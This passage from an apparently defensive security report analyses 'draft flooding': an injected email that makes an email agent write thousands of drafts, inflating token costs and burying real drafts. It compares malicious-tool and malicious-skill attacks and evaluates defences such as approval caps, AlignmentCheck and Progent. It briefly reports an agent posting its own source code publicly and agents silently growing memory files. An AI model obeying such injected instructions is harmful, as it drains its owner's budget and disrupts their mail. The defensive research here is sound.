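If N doubles, the first term doubles and the second roughly quadruples. In a run with many drafts, the second term is much larger, so the number of input tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of drafts. Output tokens grow in proportion to the number of drafts, because the model writes each draft only once.

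*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for tool-calling agents in general. A different team wrote *Breaking Agents*. The title refers to tool results that stay in the context, so the customer pays for them again at every later step. In draft flooding, most of the accumulated text is the agent's own writing, because the draft tool returns little more than an ID.

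### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. The example assumes a starting context of 5,000 tokens. Each draft adds 300 tokens, of which the model writes 250 and the software returns 50. The prices are the September 2026 list prices for Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Prices change often, so anyone repeating the calculation should check the provider's page. For now, the example ignores the discount for cached input.

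In a run of 1,000 drafts, the agent reads the starting context 1,000 times, for 5 million input tokens. Rereading the earlier drafts adds 300 × 1,000 × 999/2, or 149.85 million. The total of 154.85 million input tokens costs $619.40. The drafts' 250,000 output tokens cost another $5, so the whole run costs about $624.

| Drafts, at one per step | Input tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63,500 | $0.30 |
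| 25 | 215,000 | $0.99 |
| 100 | 1,985,000 | $8.44 |
| 500 | 39,925,000 | $162.20 |
| 1,000 | 154,850,000 | $624.40 |

Reading accounts for over 99% of the $624. The first step costs 2.5 cents, and the last, at which the model reads 304,700 tokens, costs $1.22. Up to about the 34th draft, rereading the starting context costs more than rereading the drafts, so a short flood is cheap. The ten drafts that counted as a success in Wu and colleagues' 2026 tests would cost the owner 30 cents.

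An attacker can raise the bill by asking for longer drafts, but asking for more drafts has a larger effect. Drafts that add 600 tokens each instead of 300 would roughly double the cost of the run, to $1,230. Lengthening the attack email has less effect, since another 5,000 tokens in the starting context would add $20 over 1,000 steps.

Because input tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of drafts, raising a token budget allows proportionally fewer extra drafts. A budget of one million input tokens ends the run after 67 drafts, when the owner has spent about $4.30. A budget of ten million ends it after 242 drafts, less than four times as many.

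All of this assumes that the model goes on drafting for 1,000 steps. At five seconds per step, that would take about 83 minutes.

### What changes the result

The $624 is near the top of the range for this many drafts of this length at these prices. Most changes to the setup make the run cheaper, some by a lot.

| How the agent produces 1,000 drafts | Input tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One per step, full history, no caching | 154.85 million | $624 |
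| History shortened at 50,000 tokens | 26.6 million | $111 |
| Ten per step | 15.35 million | $66 |
| 40 separate runs of 25 | 8.6 million | $39 |
| One per step, with caching | 154.85 million | $37 |
| Ten per step, with caching | 15.35 million | $10 |
| A script | about 11,000 | $0.07 |

**Batches and separate runs.** When the model writes ten drafts per answer, it reads its context 100 times instead of 1,000. Each step now adds 3,000 tokens, but the total input still falls by about 90%. Splitting the flood into separate runs also reduces the input, because each run starts with a short context. If a step cap stops the agent after 25 drafts and a timer runs it 40 times, the mailbox still gets 1,000 drafts, but the owner pays $39. A cap on each run can therefore limit the owner's bill much more than the number of drafts.

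**Caching.** Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached input on Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the normal input price, and 1.25 times the normal price to store text in the cache for five minutes. In the example, the software stores each new piece of context once, which costs about $1.50 in total. Rereading costs about $31 and output another $5. These figures assume that the opening of the context stays the same and that each step starts before the cache expires. Each read renews the storage time, so a busy agent can keep its cache for hours, but one that wakes every 30 minutes would lose a five-minute cache between runs.

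Caching doesn't change the number of tokens, and the cost of reading still grows with the square of the number of drafts. For most of its other models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. With that discount and otherwise the same prices, the run would cost about $68.

**Shortened history.** Suppose the software compresses the context to 5,000 tokens whenever it approaches 50,000. The model writes about 150 drafts between compressions. The run costs $111, plus a little over a dollar for the summaries. Because the context stops growing, the cost no longer grows with the square of the number of drafts, and each further 1,000 drafts would cost about the same as the first 1,000.

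Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of shortening history on real services by running 12 tasks with two providers under three policies: keep all earlier tool results, delete them, or replace them with short summaries of facts. Keeping everything cost 21 to 36% more than the other two policies. The saving is much smaller than in the example, probably because their tasks were far shorter than 1,000 steps and their costs already included cache discounts.

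Deleting old results makes the agent fail more often at tasks that depend on them. On a second set of tasks that required earlier results, the agent succeeded in 2 of 12 with each provider when the software deleted those results. When the software summarized them instead, the agent succeeded in 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. In a flood, deletion might even prolong the run, since an agent with no record of its drafts can't tell when it has written as many as the attacker ordered.

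**A smaller context.** The last step of the example needs 304,700 tokens of input, which fits in the one-million-token window of Anthropic's newest models but not in the window of every model still in use. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 200,000-token window, according to aicostlab's *Claude Opus 4 5*, a third-party pricing page. The model would run out of room after about 650 drafts. At the page's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the owner would by then have spent about $337. If the software compressed the context instead of stopping, the agent could continue at a lower cost per draft.

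An agent that can run code can create all the drafts with one script. If the script takes 1,000 output tokens to write and the agent needs one more step to report back, the run costs about seven cents, whether it creates 100 drafts or 100,000.

Reasoning tokens raise the cost. If the model generates 500 of them before each draft, 1,000 drafts cost another $10, or more if the software keeps the reasoning in the context. The model's price matters more, since the same run costs a tenth as much on a model with a tenth of the price per token.

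### Who pays, and when the agent stops working

Under metered billing, the provider charges the account whose credentials the agent uses. For someone who built their own agent, that is usually their own account. If a user pays a flat fee for a finished email product, its maker pays the provider for the flood, though the maker might then pass the cost on or restrict the user.

Without a spending limit, draft flooding on a metered account causes only a financial loss. This is the basic form of denial of wallet, an attack whose harm is the victim's bill for metered computing. The term is older than email agents. Zhang and colleagues note that Kelly and colleagues defined it in 2021 for serverless computing, where customers pay per request and an attacker can run up their bill by sending requests.

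A spending limit stops the financial loss, but it also interrupts the agent's service once the agent reaches it. If the limit covers one run, the flood ends and the owner can start a new task. If it covers the whole account, every other task stops too. The uncached example would reach a monthly account limit of $500 at its 893rd draft. With caching, the same flood would use only about 7% of that limit, so the attacker would need 14 such floods to exhaust it, sending one email for each.

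Subscribers lose service when a flood uses up their remaining quota, so those with less left lose it sooner. They then have to wait for the quota to reset, which could take several days if the flood comes early in the week, or an hour if it comes shortly before the reset.

A shared company account spreads the damage to people who don't use the email agent. If the sales department's agent empties a prepaid balance, the programmers' tools stop as well. If there is no spending limit, the tools keep running, but the flood is added to a large monthly bill that may not show which agent caused it. In a blog post quoted by SC Media, a security news site, Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, wrote that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance departments rarely review how agents are designed. She recommends recording how much each user, key and tool spends.

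A tight limit also stops some legitimate work, even without an attacker. When Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 ordinary jobs with a fixed budget of $0.10 each, it completed only 13. The budget cut off nine of the others.

Companies that run models on their own machines get no token bill, but the extra tokens still use up electricity and capacity. The experiments in *Beyond Max Tokens* ran on such a machine. In the most extreme case, an attack raised the energy use of Llama 3.3 70B on one set of queries from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. The attacks also cut the speed of other, harmless work on the same machine by about half, so users with no connection to the attacked agent would have noticed slower answers.

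### Measured attacks on other agents

Three studies have measured how much an attacker can inflate the cost of running an agent. None involves email, and in all three the attacker has more access than someone who can only send messages. They still help check the arithmetic, because two of them recorded what happens when an agent on a commercial service rereads a growing context.

#### A tool that delays its answer

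The factor of 658 in *Beyond Max Tokens* is the increase in Mistral Large's output tokens, from an average of 87 per query with an honest tool server to 57,255 with a malicious one. At Opus 5.5's output price, the cost per query would rise from about 0.2 cents to $1.15. A large factor can mean a modest cost when the normal task uses few tokens. Among the six models, Seed-32B had the smallest increase, about 66 times, and it used more tokens to begin with.

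The team took 185 tool servers from two collections of tool-use tasks and changed only the text that the model sees, keeping the tools' names and functions. The malicious servers made the model go through several wordy rounds before they returned the real result. The team refined the text with an automated search and tested it on 464 queries. In 76 to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the collection, the attack prolonged the run and the user still got a correct answer.

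An attacker who controls a tool server that the agent already uses can react to every call and withhold the result until the model has written enough. In draft flooding, the attacker has to persuade the model to continue through an email, without any help from the draft tool. The owner is also left with a folder full of drafts, whereas the malicious tool would have given them the correct answer.

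#### A malicious skill in OpenClaw

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) moved this kind of attack from an emulator to a full installation of OpenClaw. Their attacker publishes a skill, a package of written instructions and code that users install to give the agent a new ability. The skill makes the agent complete a pointless multi-stage verification procedure before it returns the requested information. They tested three levels of the attack on three commercial models and compared the token use with an ordinary request's.

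| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens, strongest attack | Increase | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 times | $0.02 to $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 times | $0.01 to $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 times | $0.19 to $1.01 |

These increases are far below 658 times, partly because an ordinary request in a full installation is already large. OpenClaw sends its standing instructions, workspace files and skill descriptions with every call, so an agent like this has a larger starting context (B) than the 5,000 tokens in the worked example. If B were 13,000 tokens, about the size of Gemini's whole ordinary request, 1,000 drafts would cost $656 instead of $624.

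Most of the tokens used were input, although the skill was meant to make the models write out long sequences. Under the strongest attack, Gemini produced only 1,273 output tokens but took in more than 218,000 input tokens. DeepSeek soon wrote a script to generate the sequences, and its input then stayed at about 150,000 tokens however long they were. The script reduced output, but the agent still had to call the tool at every stage and reread its context each time. A drafting script would save more tokens, because it could create every draft without calling the model again.

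Dong and colleagues' dollar figures are upper limits because they charge all input at the full price, although 91 to 95% of the input under the strongest attack was cached. If nearly all of Claude's cached tokens were rereads at a tenth of the normal price, its request would have cost a little over 20 cents instead of $1.01. In that test, Claude's context filled up so far that OpenClaw had to compress it. Claude also failed to return the expected result, so the owner would have paid several times the usual price without getting it.

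The attacker must get the victim to install the skill or get it into the agent another way. Dong and colleagues mention that prompt injection could induce an agent to create and install a malicious skill itself, so the attack might start with an email. They didn't test this. They also switched off timers during the main tests to limit their own costs.

#### Tool results that the customer pays for again and again

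Zhang and colleagues studied context growth most directly. Their attacker controls a remote tool that the agent is already allowed to call. The tool returns plausible but padded results and gives the agent a reason to call it again. The team tested six variants, including one that starts small and grows later and another designed to stay below a guessed alarm threshold. They did 243 runs across six model families, each in a fresh session, and took the token counts from the providers' usage reports.

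The researchers divided a session's total input by the input of its first call, and the highest ratio they observed was 14,293. In the worked example, the ratio is 43 for 25 drafts and 30,970 for 1,000 drafts, the latter well above that maximum. A very short first call can also produce a high ratio, so the dollar figures are easier to interpret than the ratios.

The team could calculate costs from list prices for 69 attack sessions. These averaged $0.82 and reached at most $3.40, compared with a maximum of 2.5 cents in nine harmless sessions. In the worked example, the bill passes $3.40 at the 58th draft. The researchers had limited turns and spending to protect their own accounts, and the runs averaged only about six turns, so the low maximum doesn't show that such attacks stop by themselves at a few dollars.

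Token use depended heavily on how long the agent kept going. With Llama 3.3 70B, the most direct attack ended within two turns in all nine runs and multiplied the input by an average of 23. The variant that started small multiplied it by an average of 386 on the same model. Results varied widely between repetitions of the same attack, so multiplying one measured run by a number of emails would give a poor forecast of a victim's bill.

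An attacker who controls a tool can add padding to the context at every call, but one who sends an email adds text only once. After that, the context grows only through what the agent writes and what legitimate tools return. For email, the worked example's 300 tokens per draft is therefore a more suitable assumption than the 400 to 1,000 tokens in some of the team's malicious tool results.

### Unbounded consumption in OWASP's 2026 list

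Security organisations now treat runaway spending as a distinct risk. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The ATLAS entry *Agentic Resource Consumption* describes attacks that use up an agent's budget by pushing it into expensive or needless tool calls. It lists prompt injection as one method, so the description fits draft flooding by email.

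OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, moved "unbounded consumption" from tenth to sixth place in its 2026 Top 10 risks for applications built on language models. The category covers applications without proper controls on the resources they consume. SC Media links the rise to growing concern about exhausted budgets and to the increasing complexity of agents' tools. For this edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents.

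The category also includes attackers who use a stolen key to send requests at the victim's expense, prompts that make a model reason for far too long, and competitors who query a model often enough to train a copy of it. Its new rank therefore doesn't measure how common attacks like draft flooding are. Forcepoint simulated a related scenario from the list, in which a poisoned source keeps giving an agent more to look up, and told SC Media that it had not yet seen a real case.

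In OWASP's example, as SC Media quotes it, a growing context raises the cost of a turn from roughly $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100. The cost per step in the worked example rises much more slowly, from $0.025 to about $0.14 over the same number of steps, so OWASP's agent must take in far more text per turn. At $4 per million input tokens, and ignoring output, its context would grow from 250 tokens to 125,000, or by about 1,260 tokens per turn.

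If the cost rises evenly, those 100 turns add up to about $25. OWASP puts the total at hundreds of dollars across many simultaneous or long-lived sessions. Reaching that total would take at least eight sessions of that length, or one of about 300 turns. No request triggers a rate limit, because each stays within the budget for a single request.

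## What thousands of drafts do to a mailbox

A flood of drafts takes up storage, buries the owner's real drafts, clutters searches and synchronised devices, and uses up requests that other software may need. Nobody appears to have measured these effects in a mailbox flooded by an agent. Google and Microsoft publish limits that can be used to estimate the effects on storage and requests. Given how a drafts folder works, thousands of false drafts will hide a few real ones, but slower searches and devices are only a plausible guess.

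### Storage

Google gives a personal account up to 15 gigabytes of storage, shared by Gmail, Drive and Photos. If a short text draft takes 5 kilobytes, 10,000 of them take 50 megabytes, or about 0.3% of that storage. Drafts presumably count toward the limit, because Google lists Gmail messages and attachments among the things that use storage, though it doesn't list drafts by name.

Real emails are often larger. In Android Authority's *What a 5GB storage limit means for your new Google account*, the writer's roughly 11,000 emails take up 941 megabytes, an average of about 86 kilobytes each.

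| Size of each draft | Space for 10,000 drafts | Drafts needed to fill 15 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 5 KB (short text) | 50 MB | 3,000,000 |
| 86 KB (that writer's average email) | 860 MB | about 174,000 |
| 25 MB (large attachment) | 250 GB | 600 |

Drafts with attachments fill an account far more efficiently, but the agent needs a file to attach and a draft tool that accepts one. Upload limits also slow the attack. According to Google's *Resolve errors*, the Gmail API, which lets other software use Gmail, has the same upload limit per user as IMAP, an older standard for synchronising mail. Google's *Gmail bandwidth limits* lists the IMAP limit as 500 megabytes a day for Google Workspace, its service for organisations. If personal accounts have the same limit, an agent would need at least 30 days to fill an empty one, whatever the size of the drafts.

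Outlook allows much faster uploads. Microsoft lets each app upload up to 150 megabytes to each mailbox every five minutes, so an agent could upload 600 drafts of 25 megabytes each in a little over eight hours.

Text drafts can still cause a storage problem if the account is already nearly full, often with photos. About 6,000 short drafts would fill the last 30 megabytes. Engadget's *New Google accounts may only get 5GB free storage* (2026) reports that Google is testing a smaller, 5-gigabyte allowance in some regions for new accounts without a linked phone number.

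According to Google's *Manage your storage in Drive, Gmail & Photos*, the owner of a full account can no longer send or receive email, and incoming messages go back to their senders. Uploads to Drive and photo backups also stop. The account may not recover immediately after someone deletes a large number of files, because Google's systems can take up to 72 hours to update the storage figure.

In the closest documented case, described in *Agents of Chaos*, about ten incoming emails overloaded a mail server. They totaled roughly 100 megabytes, about the size of 20,000 short drafts. Shapira and colleagues don't specify whether the server ran out of storage or reached some other limit, so the case doesn't show that drafts could have overloaded it too.

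In the same test, the researchers asked two agents to remember every conversation with the tester. Each agent kept a file that grew with every exchange, without telling the owner about the storage it used.

### Buried drafts and cluttered searches

Most people can look through their drafts folder in a few seconds. If an attack adds 10,000 drafts and the mailbox lists 50 per page, newest first, the owner's older drafts start on page 201. They are intact, and the owner can search for one if they remember a name or phrase from it. But people also use the folder as a reminder of unfinished messages, and searching is unlikely to turn up a draft they have forgotten.

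The damage is greater when the agent writes replies for the owner to approve, as in some of the setups Fowler described. A reply to a customer may be ready to send, but the owner can't easily find it among thousands of false ones in the drafts folder, so the customer gets no answer. Customers can continue to go unanswered after the agent is working normally again.

False drafts may also appear in ordinary searches because Gmail stores them as messages. If a thousand of them mention the same client, a search for that client could return mostly junk unless the owner excludes drafts.

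A phone or desktop mail program that synchronises the folder has to download the false drafts too. Downloading 10,000 short drafts uses 50 megabytes per device, which is 2% of the 2,500 megabytes a day that Google Workspace allows for IMAP downloads. This many drafts might slow an old phone, but there seem to be no published measurements. A failed synchronisation could use more data. Google's *Gmail Sync limits* warns that some email programs repeat failed actions until they use up the account's bandwidth allowance, though it doesn't connect this with drafts.

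### Requests left for other software

Gmail also limits how quickly software can create drafts. Google measures use of the API in quota units, and each new draft uses 10. A program can use up to 6,000 units a minute on one user's mailbox, enough for 600 drafts a minute, or 10,000 in about 17 minutes.

An agent that calls the model for each draft is unlikely to come near this limit, though a script could reach it. At one draft every five seconds, the agent would create 12 a minute, which is 2% of the limit.

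Google counts the 6,000 units separately for each project, meaning each piece of software or service that a developer registers with Google Cloud. A flood therefore reduces the allowance only for software that reaches the same mailbox through the same project. Zapier, a service that connects apps, describes such a shortage in *Gmail error Quota exceeded for quota metric Queries*. When a customer has many Gmail automations running at once and reaches the limit, Zapier holds back further runs.

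All programs that use the Gmail API on one user's account share a bandwidth limit and a separate limit on simultaneous requests, so one program can delay another even if they belong to different projects. *How to resolve rate-limiting error from Gmail*, a help page from the shared-inbox company Front, reports that incoming mail can reach Front late because another tool, usually backup software, has used up the account's bandwidth. A script that wrote 600 five-kilobyte drafts a minute would write 500 megabytes in under three hours and might cause a similar delay.

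Microsoft allows each app 10,000 requests to each Outlook mailbox in ten minutes, with no more than four at a time. If each draft takes one request, an app can create 1,000 drafts a minute in a mailbox, and reaching the limit mainly blocks that app's own requests.

Google also plans to charge developers whose projects use more than 80 million units a day. A script creating 600 drafts a minute in one mailbox would use 8.64 million units a day, so about ten mailboxes flooded at that rate in the same project would exceed the threshold.

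### How a flood of incoming mail differs

Floods of incoming email are much better documented than floods of drafts. In subscription bombing, an attacker enters the victim's address into thousands of online sign-up forms, and the websites then send the victim newsletters and account confirmations. *Subscription Bombing* (Payer and Wüest, 2026) analyses 46,970 unwanted emails from 24 campaigns against customers of xorlab, the security company where Wüest works.

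The average campaign delivered 1,957 emails, at 1,516 an hour, to people who normally received fewer than ten an hour. The largest delivered 4,847 in under two hours. Over 70% of the emails had a spam score low enough to reach the inbox without extra filtering, because they came from legitimate senders. An agent writing one draft every five seconds would produce 720 an hour, about half the average rate of these campaigns.

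Attackers can use such a flood to hide a genuine warning, such as a password-reset message or a receipt for a fraudulent purchase. Payer and Wüest mention a 2024 case in which someone found a confirmation for a new iPhone among the junk. This evidence comes from individual reports, not from the 24 campaigns.

In the two attacks that Payer and Wüest examined most closely, the victims received 126 password-reset emails between them. These came mainly from lifestyle and food websites, often for accounts the attackers had just created. Neither victim reported a problem with an account afterwards. Payer and Wüest suspect that the attackers planned to call the victims, pretend to be technical support and install ransomware.

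Draft flooding hides unsent writing, including the owner's unfinished messages and any replies awaiting approval. It would not hide a password-reset message, because that warning arrives in the inbox while the false drafts are in another folder. It could affect incoming warnings only indirectly, for instance if the account were so full that Gmail returned them to their senders.

New drafts usually don't trigger a notification, so a draft flood can go unnoticed until the owner opens the drafts folder, whereas the victim of a subscription bombing notices the growing inbox quickly. But a draft flood is easier to stop, because deleted drafts don't come back unless the agent or a script creates more. Newsletters keep coming until the victim unsubscribes, and only about a third of the emails in Payer and Wüest's data had an unsubscribe link in the header.

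Both kinds of flood are far smaller than an attack on the mail servers themselves. In a controlled test for *CoordMail*, Li, Lu and colleagues used 1,000 connections to produce a burst of 2.5 gigabits per second. At that rate, 10,000 short drafts would take about a sixth of a second to transmit. An email provider would hardly notice a draft flood, even if it made one customer's drafts folder unusable.

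### False drafts that someone sends or the agent reads

A false draft can do further harm as long as it stays in the mailbox. If its address fields are filled in, one click or tool call can send it. An owner who approves replies in bulk might send some by mistake, and so might an agent with a sending tool if the owner asks it to send everything waiting. Recipients would see the messages as coming from the owner. Sending a draft uses 100 Gmail quota units, so a program can send up to 60 a minute until it reaches the account's daily sending limit. There seems to be no published case of this happening after a flood.

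The agent may also read its own false drafts during a later task. If it searches for a client's name and opens 50 of them, at 250 tokens each, it adds 12,500 tokens to its context. Without caching, that costs about five cents per step at the Opus 5.5 price used earlier.

A wrong answer could do more harm than the extra token use. If the owner asks the agent what they promised the client, it might treat a false draft as something the owner wrote. False drafts that repeat the attacker's claims could also mislead the agent after the owner has deleted the original email.

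No experiment has tested whether agents misread their own drafts, but they can misread their own messages. An agent called Flux saw its user ID on messages it had sent and took them for the work of a second copy of itself. It then began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. A false draft carries the owner's name and could cause a similar mistake.

### Clearing up without losing real drafts

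Before deleting the drafts, the owner should stop the agent and any scripts or timers the agent has set up, and remove the attacker's email. Otherwise the folder may fill again.

Payer and Wüest estimate that it takes one second to delete an unwanted email by hand. At that speed, deleting 10,000 drafts would take nearly three hours. Deleting everything at once is much faster, but it also destroys the owner's real drafts. If the attack only added drafts, this may be the first permanent loss. According to Apidog's *Gmail API*, a third-party copy of Google's list of API functions, deleting a draft through the API removes it immediately and permanently instead of moving it to the trash. Anyone using a program to clear the folder should therefore save a copy of it first.

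Timestamps can help the owner separate false drafts from real ones, because even at one draft every five seconds, an agent writes far faster than a person could. The owner can keep everything from before the first false draft or after the last one and check only the drafts in between.

Timestamps alone can't reliably separate the flood's drafts from real ones, because the owner or the agent may have written real drafts during the flood. An older draft edited during the flood can also be mistaken for part of it, because its date may be that of the latest edit.

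Repeated text narrows the search further. Drafts from one injected instruction often share a subject, a recipient or whole sentences, so sorting by any of these groups many of them together. This works less well if the model varied its wording. Real drafts can also look alike, especially if the owner uses a template.

Suppose a folder holds 40 drafts from before the flood, plus 1,000 false drafts and 8 real ones written during it. The owner can use the timestamps to set aside the 40 earlier drafts. If 950 of the false drafts share a distinctive sentence that none of the real ones contain, the owner can delete those 950 together and read only the remaining 58.

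The agent software's records may make the job easier still. A complete log of the run contains the ID of every draft the agent created with its draft tool, including any legitimate ones. The log won't include drafts that the owner typed or drafts created by a script, unless the script kept its own record.

A clean-up program also has to work within Gmail's request limits. Fetching a draft with its full text uses 60 quota units, so fetching 10,000 drafts to compare their full texts takes at least 100 minutes. Deleting them without that check takes about 17 minutes.

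## Permissions, approval and checks on the instruction

Common security advice is to let an email agent write drafts but not send them. Nylas, which sells developers an interface to email services, writes in its documentation that an agent that only labels and drafts "should never hold a send tool at all". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* discusses how an attacker could use an incoming email to make a mailbox assistant forward private messages. One of its remedies is to have the user review every draft and press "send" themselves.

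The argument for this is that a draft reaches nobody until a person has looked at it, and that a bad one takes a single click to delete, whereas nobody can recall a sent email. That is true of one bad draft. It works less well for 1,000, assuming 15 seconds to review a draft and one second to delete it:

| Premise | One bad draft | 1,000 bad drafts |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches nobody | No harm outside the mailbox | Still no harm outside, but the owner pays for the tokens and can't find the real drafts |
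| A person reviews it | 15 seconds | Over four hours |
| Deleting it takes one click | One second | About 17 minutes, or one bulk deletion that also removes real drafts |

The first premise holds for any number of drafts, but it concerns harm to other people, and draft flooding harms the owner. Another problem with the second premise is that the agent has already used the tokens by the time the owner opens the folder to review the drafts.

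The advice is still worth following because it prevents unwanted sending. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, stealing private data and sending phishing emails both required the send tool, while email service pollution required only the drafting or deleting tool. An agent that can read and draft but not send or delete is therefore safe from the first two attacks, as the team defined them, but still open to flooding.

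Other safeguards that Nylas recommends have the same gap. It suggests a cap of, for example, 50 sends an hour, which an agent stuck in a sending loop would soon reach, but an agent that loops on drafts sends nothing and never reaches it. Nylas also recommends a list of approved recipients, which the software checks before sending. A developer could apply the list to drafts too, but it would block only drafts to people who aren't on it, not 1,000 drafts to a colleague who is.

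### Removing the draft tool

An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need to create drafts. OWASP recommends giving such an agent a read-only mail extension and read-only permission for the account. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* also recommends giving a model as few tools as possible. Unusually for such guidance, it warns that someone could instruct a model to perform a resource-intensive action repeatedly.

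One of OWASP's two measures is to remove the draft tool from the agent software, which leaves the model no way to request a draft. The software's credentials may still allow drafting, though, so an agent that can run code might write a script that uses them. The other measure is read-only permission, under which the email service rejects any attempt to create a draft, whether it comes from the model or from a script.

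The drafts folder is then safe, but an injected instruction could still use up the token budget by making the agent search the mailbox or reread messages repeatedly. If each search returned a lot of text, the context would grow faster than in a draft flood.

OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency, meaning that a system has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Draft flooding can involve both excessive agency and unbounded consumption, which rank third and sixth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

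Most owners want some replies written for them, so permanently removing the drafting tool would be a loss. Fowler describes a compromise used by someone he talked to. The agent has read-only access to the mail and no internet connection, and it writes its replies to a plain text file for a person to review. If an attacker ordered 1,000 replies from this agent, the owner could delete one very long file without touching the drafts folder, though the agent would still have used tokens to write them. Fowler concedes that this setup is far less capable than a full email agent, and the owner has to copy each good reply into the mail program by hand.

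### Asking the owner first

Agent software can also keep the draft tool but ask the owner before using it. Of the 63 applications that Wu and colleagues tested, 57 (90.48%) carried out mailbox actions without asking the user to confirm each one. The other six required confirmation for "sensitive operations", but the paper doesn't specify whether these included creating drafts. The attack eventually extracted the test data from all 63 applications, and the paper doesn't explain how it got past the confirmation in those six.

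Requiring the owner's approval before each draft would stop a flood very early. The software holds the model's tool call and shows it to the owner, and the agent creates no drafts and uses no tokens while it waits. An owner who asked for a summary has good reason to refuse a request to create a draft. In the worked example, the agent would have spent 2.5 cents by the first request.

If the software only reports to the model that the owner declined a request, the model may try again with a different subject line, and the owner gets a second request. Ending the run after a refusal avoids this.

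If the owner has to approve each draft, the attack uses up their time instead of the mailbox. At five seconds each, approving or refusing 1,000 drafts takes 83 minutes, and an owner who has clicked "yes" forty times may stop reading the requests. Even without an attack, someone who gets 30 drafted replies a day has to approve each one before the agent writes it to the mailbox, then review it again before sending. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper on restricting what agents can do, rejects approval of every tool call because it takes too much effort and removes the benefit of having an agent.

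Email agents usually ask for approval only before risky actions. Nylas estimates that these make up roughly 5 to 10% of what an email agent does, and gives examples such as writing to a new domain or replying in a legal matter. This approach doesn't help against flooding, because no single draft looks risky.

A better fit is one approval for a stated number of drafts. Suppose the owner asks for replies to this morning's customer emails:

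1. The software counts the matching emails and finds 12.
2. It asks the owner to approve up to 12 drafts and lists the emails they will answer.
3. After the owner agrees, the software allows 12 draft calls and subtracts one for each call.
4. It blocks the 13th call and asks again, or ends the run.

If one of those 12 emails comes from an attacker, the agent might use all 12 drafts on the injected instruction. The owner would then have 12 bad drafts to delete and 11 customers still waiting, which is annoying but manageable.

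The software has to count the drafts, because an injected instruction can influence the model's count. The number of drafts needed should come from the owner's request or a mailbox search, since an attacker can write any number into an email. The software should also write the approval request, because a model misled by an injected email might repeat the email's false story to justify 1,000 drafts. An owner who expected 12 drafts can much more easily refuse a request for 1,000 if it comes without that story.

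### Defences tested against the same attack

Permissions and approval restrict what the agent can do after it has read a malicious email. Other defences try to recognise the email, ideally before the agent reads it, or keep the model from obeying it. Wu and colleagues ran 120 of their attack emails through the four most-downloaded suitable spam and phishing classifiers on Hugging Face. Each classifier flagged between 6 and 11 of them (5.00 to 9.17%). The team suggests that such classifiers mainly detect signs like suspicious links and requests for passwords, which an email written for an agent doesn't need.

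The team then repeated its 480 trials with 11 defences, one at a time. Two were existing systems that check the agent's actions: AlignmentCheck, part of the open-source agent protections in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), and Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues. Three others, which the team built itself, target the false claims about the mailbox that its attack relies on.

| Defence | What it does | Successful attacks (of 480) | Rate |
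|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 353 | 73.54% |
| Spotlighting | Labels email text with its origin | 350 | 72.92% |
| Instructional | Warns the model that email text is untrusted | 348 | 72.50% |
| Delimiters | Puts boundary markers around email text | 347 | 72.29% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after the email | 342 | 71.25% |
| Email-state prompt (own) | Tells the model not to act on unverified claims about the mailbox | 291 | 60.63% |
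| Simple detector | A second model looks for injected instructions | 341 | 71.04% |
| BIPIA-style detector | A second model looks for attempts to override the user's request | 337 | 70.21% |
| Email-state detector (own) | A second model looks for unverified claims tied to risky actions | 334 | 69.58% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model compares the agent's reasoning with the user's goal | 180 | 37.50% |
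| Progent | Rules limit the tools and values the agent can use | 128 | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard (own) | Software checks the claim against the real mailbox | 0 | 0.00% |

The results for the four generic prompt defences and the three detectors all fall within the 95% confidence interval for no defence (69.42 to 77.29%), so they helped very little, if at all. Nylas recommends boundary markers too, but warns that they won't stop a determined attacker. These results support that warning.

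The team's own prompt did better, at 60.63%. It tells the model not to take a "high-impact" action merely because an email claims the mailbox needs it. The actions it names include sending, forwarding, deleting and modifying the mailbox's state. It doesn't name drafting, so the model has to judge whether creating a draft counts as modifying that state.

The email-state detector may have done little because it only triggered a warning. When it rated an email as high risk, the software put the warning in front of the text and passed both to the agent, without removing the email or blocking any tool. The agent's model still determined whether the agent followed the email's instructions.

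#### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck uses a second model as a judge. Before the agent acts, the judge reads the user's request, the agent's reasoning and the proposed action. If the action seems to serve a goal other than the user's, the software blocks it. According to *LlamaFirewall*, the judge reads the reasoning because it often includes why the agent is acting, for instance that it is transferring money because a website told it to.

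This works best when the agent's reasoning departs from the user's task, and Wu and colleagues designed their emails so that it wouldn't. Two reviewers read the visible reasoning in all 353 attacks that succeeded without a defence. In every case, the agent had accepted the false claim and concluded that it had to carry out the attacker's action before it could finish the user's task. The agent would therefore still seem to a judge to be working for its owner, which may explain why 180 attacks got through.

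A flood gives the judge more evidence, because 200 drafts in response to a request for one summary look odd whatever the agent's reasoning. But the judge also has to process a longer history at each step. If it reprocesses the whole history every time, as the agent's model does, it could roughly double input tokens.

#### Progent

Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the values it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any mail, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

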